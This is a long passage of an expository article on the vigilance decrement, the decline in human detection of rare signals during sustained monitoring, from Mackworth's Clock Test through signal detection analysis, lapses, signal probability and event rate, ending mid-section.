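# The vigilance decrement and the limits of sustained human monitoring

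## What the vigilance decrement is and how it was found

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare, unpredictable signals the longer they monitor for them. Vigilance here means watching or listening for such signals over a long period. As the decline sets in, people miss more signals or respond more slowly, and it often begins within the first half hour. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, when they encountered it as a military problem.

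Radar operators on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay for German submarines had to watch a screen through long flights for the small spot of light that meant a U-boat. They were trained and had every reason to care about the result, but they missed more of these spots the longer they were on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review chapter on the work of tank crews. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). The Royal Air Force needed to know how long an operator's shift should be.

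### The Clock Test

Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to a laboratory task. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, that moved in a circle over a plain white surface in equal jumps, one every second. Rarely, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key when it did. In the main version, the session lasted two hours, and the watcher sat alone, as an operator would.

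Accounts differ on how often the double jump came. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both can be right if the double jumps fell within part of each half hour. Broadbent, who describes the experiments from Mackworth's 1950 monograph in *Perception and Communication* (1958), does mention that some gaps between double jumps were much longer than others.

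Vigilance research uses a few recurring terms. Suppose someone is watching from a window for a delivery van. Every passing vehicle is an event, because the person has to look at it and decide whether it is the van. The delivery van is the signal. Going to the door when it arrives is a hit, failing to notice it is a miss, and going to the door for a neighbour's van is a false alarm. The event rate is the number of vehicles per minute, and the signal probability is the share of them that are the delivery van. In the Clock Test, the event rate was 60 jumps a minute, and 12 of the roughly 1,800 jumps in a half hour were signals, so the signal probability was about one in 150.

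Mackworth compared the half hours of the two-hour watch and found that people did considerably better in the first than in any later one. The National Academies put the fall at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline after that. Noyes notes in a short history of the field that detection also became slower.

The size of the loss varies from one laboratory to another. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces three early curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from about 85 percent of signals to about 75. The other two start at roughly 67 and 72 percent and end slightly above 50. Even in the mildest case, misses rise from about 15 to about 25 in every hundred signals, an increase of two thirds.

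Mackworth found the same decline with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which the signal was a slightly longer tone, which suggests that people were not simply bored with an odd clock. After the Royal Air Force heard of the results, its own records of submarine detections were sorted by time since the start of the operator's watch and showed a similar rapid drop. Broadbent took this as evidence that the effect was not peculiar to the test or the laboratory. However, he reports the comparison without figures, and the records include only submarines that somebody detected, so the inference assumes that operators had as many chances to detect one late in a watch as early in it.

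### What brought detection back

Mackworth then changed the conditions one at a time. When two people took alternate half hours at the clock, detection stayed roughly constant, because half an hour away was enough for each person to recover full efficiency.

Feedback also prevented the decline. Shortly after each signal, watchers heard over a loudspeaker whether they had detected or missed it, and they maintained their detection rate for the full two hours. Feedback had the same effect in the listening task. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, prevented the decline too, while dummy tablets had no effect.

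Reviews disagree about whether it helps to urge people to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* lists a telephone call as an "interruption" that reduced the decline, but says that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Broadbent's fuller description shows that the experimenter made this call an hour into the watch to ask the watcher to do even better for the rest of the test. Detection returned to its full level, then fell again over the next half hour.

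Urging people in advance did not prevent the decline. Mackworth set up a second display on which an aircraft moved over a map, and told people to be on high alert and expect more signals once the aircraft entered a danger zone, which it did after an hour. Their performance declined just as much as that of people who had received no special instructions.

A telephone call in the middle of the watch asking for more effort helped for about half an hour, but a warning given in advance did not help. It is hard to say whether the request itself or the interruption helped, because the call also meant a ringing telephone and a human voice after an hour alone, and no condition in these accounts separates the two. Shalev reports that people who had to listen for a possible call while watching the clock did worse overall, apart from a sharp improvement once the message came.

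Other researchers soon found that being alone strongly affected performance. When the psychologist D. C. Fraser ran the Clock Test while sitting in the room, he did not get the usual decline. He suspected that his presence was the reason, and a direct comparison on a different task supported this. People looking for an occasional circle of unusual size performed much better with the experimenter in the room. Physical inactivity does not seem to cause the decline. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had people press a second key for every ordinary jump, which kept them busy every second of the watch, and the decline still appeared.

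### How fast the decline comes

The usual figures for the time course come from Warren Teichner's 1974 review. According to the National Academies' summary of it, the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, it can appear in the first few minutes.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, had reached much the same result from 37 studies, and that report shows his method. When he plotted the detection rates from all the studies against time on watch, the points showed almost no trend. The studies started from very different levels, and hardly any had properly measured how well their subjects could detect the signal when fresh. Teichner therefore took the best score that each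 study reported in the first 30 minutes as its starting level. He sorted the studies into bands ten percentage points wide, drew a curve through each band by eye, and then smoothed the curves on the assumption that they all had the same shape. He found an average loss of 10 percent, half of it in the first 15 minutes and almost all of it within about 35.

That procedure can overstate or understate the decrement. The best of several noisy early scores is partly due to luck, so later scores will tend to be lower even if nobody's vigilance has changed. But many of the studies reported only one score for every 20 or 30 minutes, which blends the steepest part of the fall into the starting level and hides it. Teichner conceded that his estimates of the starting levels were "undoubtedly in large error" and that no available study fully met his criteria.

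Losses also varied widely around the 10 percent figure, with far larger losses in a considerable number of experiments and smaller ones in about as many. The large losses came mostly from tasks in which the eye had to follow a moving pointer, search several places or cope with flashing lights, and Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. He excluded one such task, a clock with a continuously sweeping hand, from the curves because its losses were so extreme. Radar work had prompted the research, but only two usable sets of data came from simulated radar, and neither showed a decline.

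Still, a steep early fall that levels off is what most later work has found as well, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that modellers have often fitted it with an exponential function. In its simplest form this is

$$P(t) = P_\infty + (P_0 - P_\infty)\,e^{-kt}$$

where $P(t)$ is the hit rate after $t$ minutes, $P_0$ the rate at the start, $P_\infty$ the level at which it settles, and $k$ the speed of the fall. Suppose a group starts at 85 percent, settles at 75, and loses half of the difference in the first 15 minutes. Then $k$ is about 0.046 per minute, and the hit rate is 80 percent after 15 minutes, 77 after 35 and just under 76 after an hour. The average over a whole two-hour watch is about 77 percent, over one hour 78, and over half an hour 80. On these assumptions, cutting a watch from two hours to one gains very little, since most of the damage is done by then.

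These findings describe groups. Individual watchers rarely follow such a curve, as Hemmerich and colleagues point out, and some do not decline at all. If ten people each hold steady and then drop abruptly at different times, their average still slopes down smoothly. According to Broadbent, Mackworth's subjects who made few mistakes at the start declined little, while those who made many got even worse after half an hour. Gizmodo reports that Brian Shackel, who took the Clock Test in a 1952 sleep deprivation experiment, did not get any worse even after days of sleep deprivation. A supervisor can use the group curve to plan a rota, but not to predict how a particular person will perform.

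A lower hit rate may mean that the watcher has become worse at telling signals from other events (lower sensitivity), or that the watcher wants more evidence before reporting a signal (a higher criterion). Counting hits alone is not enough to tell which.

### Vigilance, arousal and alertness

Researchers often use "vigilance" interchangeably with arousal, alertness and sustained attention. Hemmerich and colleagues propose a way to distinguish these terms. In their scheme, arousal is the body's general level of activation, which ranges from sleep to over-excitement. Alertness is its psychological side, a readiness to respond to whatever may happen. Neither is directed at a specific thing, so someone just woken by a loud noise can be aroused and alert without watching for anything in particular.

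Vigilance has an object, since the watcher attends to a chosen source for a specified signal. Sustained attention also has an object, so the distinction between the two is less clear. Hemmerich and colleagues base it on how much processing the task demands from moment to moment. On their account, a driver on a long, empty highway, who needs to respond only occasionally, is exercising vigilance, while the same driver in rush-hour city traffic is exercising sustained attention. Many researchers would call both sustained attention.

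Mackworth himself did not keep to such a scheme. His 1956 definition, quoted in *Effects of Vigilance Decrement on the Recognition of Embedded Figures* (Daniel, 1971), describes vigilance as a state of readiness to detect small, specified changes at random intervals, which is somewhere between alertness and monitoring. Usage differs more in other fields. Neurophysiologists use the word for a stage between sleep and over-excitement, and psychiatrists speak of hypervigilance in people with post-traumatic stress disorder who see threats in harmless things.

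*The vigilance decrement* rejects the complaint that the term is unclear and argues that human performance researchers largely agree on it. They may agree on the term, but the tests used to study it differ considerably. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, for example, people respond as fast as they can to every stimulus, so they don't have to distinguish signals from other stimuli, and performance is usually measured by response speed. The Clock Test requires a judgement every second, and the correct judgement is almost always the same. A decline on one test need not imply a decline on the other. Shalev leaves open whether losses that develop over minutes, which researchers can now produce with harder tasks, are the same phenomenon as losses over an hour.

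Someone staffing a real watch can judge a study's relevance better by the task its subjects performed than by its label. Daniel reproduces a useful checklist that the researcher J. J. McGrath drew up in 1963. Signals should be infrequent, irregular in time and greatly outnumbered by other events; the watcher's responses should not affect when signals come; and the task should be long and continuous. The further a study departs from these conditions, the less it applies to a real watch.

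Work that requires sustained monitoring includes factory inspection, baggage screening, air traffic control, running nuclear power plants, long-distance driving and monitoring patients' vital signs. Anyone who assigns people to this work needs to know how many signals they are likely to miss as the watch goes on, and how to reduce that number.

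## Measuring whether a watcher is getting worse

Suppose a watcher reports 85 percent of signals in the first half hour and 70 percent in the last. The watcher's sensitivity may have fallen, or only their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a signal, may have risen. For example, someone expecting a delivery who has gone to the door four times for a neighbour's van will want a better look at the next van before getting up. They will miss some deliveries as a result, even though their eyesight and attention are as good as ever.

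A supervisor needs data on false alarms to tell whether a watcher has become worse at distinguishing signals from non-signals or more reluctant to report them (*Beyond detection rate*, 2025). In the first case, the watcher reports fewer signals and more non-signals. In the second, the watcher reports fewer of both.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets set out in 1954, expresses this reasoning as two numbers. The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a signal, and that the amount varies even between events of the same kind. The variation comes partly from the events, such as vans seen in different light, and partly from the watcher's senses and judgement. On a plot of how often each amount of evidence occurs, ordinary vehicles form a bell curve at the low end and delivery vans form another further up. The curves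 overlap because some neighbours' vans look much like delivery vans. The watcher picks a cutoff and reports every event that exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the delivery-van curve above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the ordinary-vehicle curve above it.

Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the centres. The watcher favours neither answer when c = 0 and is reluctant to report when c is positive.

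Both numbers follow from the two rates by way of a function called z, which converts a share of a bell curve into a distance from its centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets provide it as NORM.S.INV. Put the halfway point at zero, so that the signal curve centres on d′/2 and the other curve on −d′/2. The centre of the signal curve then lies d′/2 − c above the cutoff, which makes z(hit rate) equal to d′/2 − c. By the same argument, z(false-alarm rate) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting these leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

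$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

Now suppose that false alarms fell from 5 percent of ordinary events to 2 percent while hits fell from 85 percent to 70. In the first half hour, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.68 and c is 0.30. In the last half hour, d′ is 2.58 and c is 0.76. Sensitivity barely changed, but the criterion more than doubled. If only sensitivity had changed, hits would have fallen to about 84 percent instead of 70, so nearly all the extra misses come from the watcher's greater reluctance to report a signal.

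A watcher may miss a signal because they are reluctant to report doubtful cases or because they can no longer tell signals from noise. The damage is the same, but the remedy differs. A supervisor can ask a reluctant watcher to report doubtful cases too, which would do little for someone who can no longer tell the difference.

### When false alarms are too rare to count

The formulas can mislead badly when false alarms are very rare, as they are for most watchers. Suppose each of the two half hours contains 50 ordinary events and the watcher raises no false alarms. The function z has no finite value at zero, so the analyst has to enter something else. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of events, which gives 0.5/51, or about 1 percent. With 1 percent entered for both periods, the fall in hits from 85 to 70 percent lowers d′ from 3.36 to 2.85, which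 now looks like a clear loss of sensitivity.

But the watcher's true false-alarm rates could have been 0.5 percent in the first period and 0.1 percent in the last. In that case d′ was 3.61 in both periods, and only the criterion changed. At those rates, 50 events will usually produce no false alarms, so the analyst would see the same data.

Some researchers measure sensitivity with A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and supposedly needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't solve the problem. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed fixed. An index with the half-event correction performed much better. Still, no correction can make up for events that nobody observed, as the case of the 50 events shows.

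In 2021, Luna and colleagues reported a highly significant fall in A′ over the session in a large study using the ANTI-Vea, a computer test of attention. The fall appeared only in people whose false alarms started close to zero and so had little room to decrease.

### The dispute over sensitivity

From the first year they measured sensitivity (d′), researchers disagreed about what happens to it during a watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published experiments in which time on watch raised the criterion but did not change d′. But *The vigilance decrement* notes that hits had not declined in that study, so there was no decrement for the criterion to explain.

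In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported the opposite. Their watchers looked for occasional brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand, and d′ fell as the watch went on. It fell even under forced choice, where watchers must pick when the signal came and so cannot withhold a report.

Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and people judged each time whether it was slightly brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory guessed that sensitivity suffers only when a task calls for difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* finds that unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen sensitivity fall at every level of difficulty they tried, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. Jane Mackworth later compared the smoothly moving clock with the jumping one from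 Norman Mackworth's original research. She found that d′ fell only with the smooth one, the kind of display Teichner had left out of his curves.

By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, could draw on several dozen studies, about half of the newer ones from industry. He concluded that sensitivity was not very likely to fall with typical displays, and that it fell by about 20 percent when it did. The criterion rose consistently, and this rise often explained the whole fall in hits. A classification of tasks and a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies later persuaded many researchers that sensitivity does fall, particularly when events come fast.

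Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that view in 2016. They argued that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that false alarms are near zero from the start, which makes a rising criterion look like falling sensitivity. In their experiment, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals in a stream of other words. According to *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* by Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, each block of 100 words contained ten signals, such as "cougar" or "squirrel". For one group, the other 90 were words like "apple" and "phone". For the other group, ten of those 90 were lures, words for animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster", which people sometimes reported by mistake.

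Thomson and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in both groups when they counted all responses. When they compared signals only with lures, where false alarms were common enough to count, the criterion still rose but sensitivity no longer fell.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied with several objections in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Lures add a third kind of event, which creates two cutoffs and three possible sensitivities, but the standard formulas assume two kinds of event and one cutoff. Too many zero false-alarm rates distort estimates of both the criterion and sensitivity, so they cannot count as evidence for the criterion alone. The participants had also done the task online, wherever and with whomever they liked.

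The point about zero rates is correct, but it isn't evidence of lost sensitivity, because it means that many older studies can't support either conclusion. The objection to three kinds of event has some force, since people might become worse at telling animals from objects while staying just as good at telling squirrels from lobsters. But Fraulini and colleagues also argued that the many neutral words would use up the mental resources needed to tell signals from lures. If so, sensitivity to that difference should have fallen, and it didn't.

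The same five researchers, Claypoole and colleagues, then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students. They found nearly the same trends in hits, false alarms and response times as Thomson's group had, which largely removes the worry about online testing. Sensitivity rose over the 12 minutes, whether they measured it by d′, by A′ or against the lures alone, and participants grew more reluctant to report. The researchers still warned against applying the lure-based measures broadly, partly because the lures had reduced hits as well as adding false alarms.

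### Separating lapses from reluctance

Both formulas assume that the watcher is paying attention. If the watcher with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms daydreams for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses, hits fall to 68 percent and false alarms to 4 percent. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.22 instead of 2.68 and a c of 0.64 instead of 0.30, as though the watcher had become less sensitive and more reluctant to report, even though neither changed during the time spent watching. Forced choice does not solve this, because someone who was not looking has to guess, and guesses lower the score. So even Mackworth and Taylor's result could partly reflect lapses.

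Two rates cannot separate four possible causes, but signals of varying strength can. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, give a clear account of the method. Suppose people must report when the gap between two dots exceeds a certain width, and the gap varies from one event to the next. Plotting the share of events reported against the width of the gap gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. In the notation used here, their model of it is

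$$P(\text{report}) = (1-\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-k}{\tau}\right) + \lambda g$$

where $x$ is the strength of the evidence in the event (here, the gap), $k$ the cutoff, $\tau$ the noise in the watcher's judgement, $\lambda$ the share of events that fall in a lapse, and $g$ the chance of guessing "signal" during one. $\Phi$ is the reverse of z and turns a distance back into a share.

Each cause changes the curve in a different way. A stricter criterion moves it to the right, because the watcher needs a wider gap before reporting it. Lower sensitivity flattens it. Lapses lower the top, because an attentive person would report a huge gap every time, however strict the criterion. Guesses raise the bottom. If a watcher lapses on 10 percent of events and guesses "signal" on a fifth of those, the curve runs from 2 percent to 92 percent instead of from 0 to 100.

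The method needs a lot of data, and a vigilance task provides few signals per person. *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2020) therefore pools data from 99 people in one statistical model that estimates individual and group curves together. Participants judged gaps between dots for 20 minutes. From the first four minutes to the last four, the criterion rose, lapses became more frequent and sensitivity fell. The journal version appeared in 2021 as *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*.

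Later studies confirmed the changes in criterion and lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted curves to ANTI-Vea data from 553 people and found no change in sensitivity. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's subjects, who had to remember the standard gap, had lost some precision in that memory rather than in their perception. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran the dot task online with groups of 102 and 192. They found decisive evidence, the top grade on the usual scale for such analyses, that the criterion rose, lapses increased and people guessed "signal" less often during lapses. Their evidence on sensitivity was too weak to show whether it changed. A preregistered replication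 by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement to changes in criterion and lapses.

The strongest evidence against a loss of sensitivity comes from a later preprint, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. To encourage such a loss, the researchers had 356 participants judge gaps against a remembered standard at 40 events a minute, with the dots embedded in moving visual noise. They found decisive evidence that sensitivity did not decline. They also reanalysed an earlier study, most likely McCarley and Yamani's, and concluded that its apparent loss came from a badly specified model. If that is right, the memory explanation has no loss of sensitivity to account for.

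Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler method. They showed a continuous stream of images, 90% of them for 1.64 seconds and the rest for 2.04 seconds, and required participants to judge each one "short" or "long". This let them distinguish a failure to respond from a "no". Such failures became more common, but they did not cause the rise in the criterion, and d′ did not change.

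Given these studies, the best first guess about any watcher whose hits are falling is a rising criterion and more frequent lapses. A real loss of sensitivity seems to be the exception, but it remains possible for displays like the smoothly moving clock. None of the recent studies used such a display, and none of those with a stated duration ran longer than 20 minutes.

A steady hit rate can also hide changes. Gyles and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw four three-digit numbers that averaged about 490 in normal traffic and 510 in an attack. The analysis covered 180 people. Hits and false alarms hardly changed between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch. According to the researchers' model, lapses rose from 5 to 7 percent of events and people guessed "attack" less often when they lapsed, but they also became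 better at estimating the average. These changes were small and partly cancelled each other out.

### Deciding and reacting

A watcher can get worse at making the right decision or at responding quickly. On some watches the signal is unmistakable, so the speed of the response is what matters. Luna and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, which is detecting the critical event among others, from arousal vigilance, which is staying alert enough to react fast.

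The ANTI-Vea, built in 2018, measures executive and arousal vigilance in one session, along with other functions of attention. *The vigilance decrement* describes its three kinds of trial. On about half, people report which way the central arrow in a row is pointing. On about a quarter, which measure executive vigilance, that arrow sits slightly above or below its usual place, and people who notice must press a different key. On the remaining quarter, which measure arousal vigilance, a running timer suddenly replaces the arrows, and people stop it as fast as they can with any key, much as in the psychomotor vigilance task.

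Executive and arousal vigilance decline in different ways. Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues describe the executive decrement as a change in willingness to respond, and the arousal decrement as slower and more variable reactions. A lapse in the timer trials is an excessively slow response, which differs slightly from a lapse in a psychometric curve, where the watcher's answer doesn't depend on the event.

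It is less certain how separate the two abilities are. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a clock for double jumps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. They were best at detecting jumps and avoiding false reports when they responded fastest to the light. Buck reviewed the early studies in 1966 and concluded that slower reactions and missed signals were signs of the same underlying change. Someone judging a real watch should measure whichever ability the job depends on. Slower reactions can be treated as a warning about detection, but not as a substitute for measuring it.

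### What to record on a real watch

The log should record every report with its time, including reports that proved wrong, and the number of ordinary events the watcher inspected in each period. A log of only confirmed detections leaves out misses and false alarms. The number of ordinary events is needed to judge the false alarm rate. Three false alarms in an hour is a high rate if the watcher inspected 60 bags, but a low one if the watcher inspected 3,000.

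The record of a watcher's performance should include raw counts as well as percentages. With 85 percent hits and no false alarms, the half-event correction gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.4 if there were 50 ordinary events and about 4.8 if there were 5,000. A watcher who sees fewer ordinary events towards the end of a shift would therefore seem to lose sensitivity even if their performance had not changed. To avoid this, a supervisor can compare periods with similar numbers of events and combine counts from many watches before calculating d′. Even then, if false alarms stay close to zero, the supervisor should report the fall in hits and say that its cause is unknown.

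Supervisors can ask watchers to log doubtful events as well as those they would act on, and to mark each report as sure or doubtful. This gives more false alarms to count and lets the supervisor calculate d′ twice, once from the sure reports alone and once from all of them. Broadbent and Gregory used ratings of this kind in 1965. In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson recommended plotting hits against false alarms at several levels of the criterion, using signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, and aiming for a false-alarm rate above 2 percent.

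On most jobs nobody knows how many signals the watcher missed, so the supervisor has to insert test signals. These should vary in strength, and some should be obvious enough that any attentive person would notice them. Missing an obvious signal points to a lapse in attention, while missing only faint ones points to reluctance to report a signal or difficulty telling signals from noise. How quickly the watcher responds to the obvious signals also measures alertness.

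Test signals should still be rare, because people report more readily when signals are common. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, both hits and false alarms rose as the share of signals increased from 2 to 36 percent. A supervisor who tests a watcher with a signal every few minutes is therefore measuring performance at a much busier job than the real watch. The psychologist Harry Jerison had a similar concern about laboratory studies. He recalled in 1977 that Don Norman had once advised him to change his vigilance experiments so that people would raise more false alarms. Jerison objected that this might remove what he was trying to study.

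## Predicting the decline from the task

A feature of the task can make people miss more signals from the first minute of a watch, make their detection rate fall faster as the watch goes on, or do both. Shortening the watches on a rota only reduces the losses that build up during a watch.

In 1959 Jerison proposed a formula that works as a checklist of these features. The National Academies chapter gives a later version:

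$$P = f(M, S, U, B, C)$$

Here $P$ is performance, $M$ the sense the watcher uses, $S$ how noticeable the signals are, $U$ the uncertainty about when and where they will come, $B$ the background of ordinary events and $C$ the complexity of the task. Nobody has worked out $f$, so the formula cannot predict the hit rate for a particular job. But researchers have varied each feature separately, and some affect performance much more than others.

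### Signal probability

People detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common, but they also raise more false alarms. In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds for 40 minutes. The signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger. Five groups each worked at a different signal probability, from 2 to 36 percent. The extra hits and false alarms at higher probabilities came from a lower criterion for reporting a signal, not from better sensitivity.

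Rarity also affected the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement*, the criterion in this experiment rose during the session, and it rose more in the groups with the rarest signals. Smaller differences in probability may not matter much. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) tested 56 people with signal probabilities of 10, 15 and 20 percent and found a clear decline despite these differences. A supervisor who doubles the number of signals will therefore probably not remove the decline.

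Performance depends on how often people expect signals as well as how often signals appear. In several studies described in the National Academies chapter, some people trained with frequent signals and others with rare ones. Those trained with frequent signals did better in the later test, whether its signals were frequent or rare.

The psychologist A. Craig used watchers' expectations to explain the decline itself. In 1955 Deese had described the watcher as continually averaging past events to predict future ones. Craig added that experienced watchers tend to make about as many reports as there are signals, a habit called probability matching. New watchers overestimate how common signals are, so they report too often at first and cut back as they learn the true rate.

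Suppose an inspector expects 40 faulty parts in every thousand, but the true number is 20. At first the inspector reports 40 parts, 17 correctly and 23 wrongly. After learning the true rate, the inspector reports 20 parts, 14 correctly and 6 wrongly. Sensitivity (d′) is about 3.0 both times, but the inspector now misses 6 faulty parts instead of 3.

Craig's 1978 reanalysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. If the account is right, part of the decline is learning, and people who know the true signal rate from the start should decline less. The cybersecurity experiment by Gyles and colleagues is consistent with this prediction. Participants practised with signals on half of the trials, but the researchers warned them that signals would be less frequent in the real session. The participants' criterion then stayed the same for all 12 minutes.

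Probability matching cannot be the whole explanation, though. People's performance on Norman Mackworth's clock test recovered after a half-hour break, and a break does not make people forget how rare the signals are. Learning the true signal rate also does not explain why people increasingly miss obvious signals.

### Rare signals in visual search

People who search still images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported this in 2005, and it became known as the low-prevalence effect (prevalence means signal probability). In later experiments, making the signal rare has been enough to raise misses from about 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

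*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that searching an image differs from watching for a brief signal because the image stays until the searcher moves on. The searcher therefore has to decide when to stop looking as well as how much evidence to require. In Wolfe's model of the task, the rarity of targets can affect both decisions.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of low signal prevalence (1 to 30 percent) with medium prevalence (40 to 60 percent), drawn from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when signals were rare, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

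The shift was larger in studies that gave people feedback after every image. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80 or 20 percent of the images contained a signal. When signals were rarer, people who got feedback missed a larger share of them and gave up sooner on empty images. Without feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change, but people raised more false alarms. Since many real searchers get little immediate feedback, laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect on them.

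This seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that feedback prevented the decline in his clock test. The results probably differ because Mackworth told his watchers about each signal they had caught or missed. People who get feedback on every image mostly hear that they were right to report nothing, which teaches them not to expect signals.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, when nearly every case was cancer-free. A special reading session also lacks the pressures of a clinic, so the rarity of cancer may not account for the whole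 gap.

Even common searches can involve rare signals, because some types of signal appear less often than others. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

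The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices did not miss a larger share of the rare lesions than of the common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

The low-prevalence effect is separate from the vigilance decrement. It concerns how often people miss signals when signals are rare, whether or not their performance declines over time. A baggage screener might miss 30 percent of weapons throughout a shift, in which case a shorter shift would not lower the miss rate.

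### Event rate

A faster stream of events lowers detection and usually makes it decline more steeply over time. According to the National Academies, several researchers consider event rate the most powerful task feature.

Loeb and Binford, Taub and Osborne, and Parasuraman found that people did worse when events came faster, even when the probability of a signal was kept equal. This control mattered because experimenters usually raised the event rate by adding ordinary events while keeping the number of signals the same, which also made signals less probable. With 30 signals an hour, going from 5 to 30 events a minute cuts the signal probability from 10 percent to less than 2 percent.

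One reason is that a slow stream of events lets people rest. With 5 evenly spaced events a minute, a watcher has 12 seconds between events and can ignore the display for most of that time. With 30 a minute, the watcher has only 2 seconds, some of which go to judging the event. Scerbo and colleagues tested this idea by making the timing of events irregular, so that people could never safely look away, and performance got worse. People also respond more slowly to a second task when events in the main one come faster, which suggests that a fast stream leaves them less spare capacity.

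Two experiments by Skinner's group fit the same pattern but don't prove it. In the 2025 experiment, Skinner and colleagues showed ordinary images for 0.8 seconds and found that d′ fell over time. In their 2026 experiment, images lasted about twice as long and d′ held steady. But the 2026 experiment also required a response to every image, which could explain the difference.

Some displays, such as a live video feed, have no separate events to count. The false-alarm rate then depends on how many decisions the watcher makes per minute, which nobody can observe. Jane Mackworth (1965) faced this problem with a smoothly moving clock hand in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*. She tried assuming one decision every five seconds and then about thirty times as many. The choice had a large effect on d′ but very little on its decline during the watch. To measure the decline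 on a video feed, a supervisor can therefore choose a reasonable interval, as long as it stays the same from one period to the next.

### Comparing with memory or with what is in view

Researchers divide vigilance tasks by the kind of comparison they require. In a successive task, the watcher compares each event with a remembered standard. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is in view. Deciding whether a passing van is the right shade of blue is a successive task, while deciding whether two vans parked side by side are the same shade is a simultaneous one.

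In 1979 Parasuraman compared successive and simultaneous tasks using sounds. In the successive task, people listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of otherwise identical ones, so they had to remember the usual loudness. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone inside one of a series of noise bursts. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes, and at both speeds about one in 15 was a signal.

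Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, but sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task. People rated their confidence after every sound, so Parasuraman could analyze more than one level of the criterion. This makes the result less likely than most to be affected by false alarms being too rare to count.

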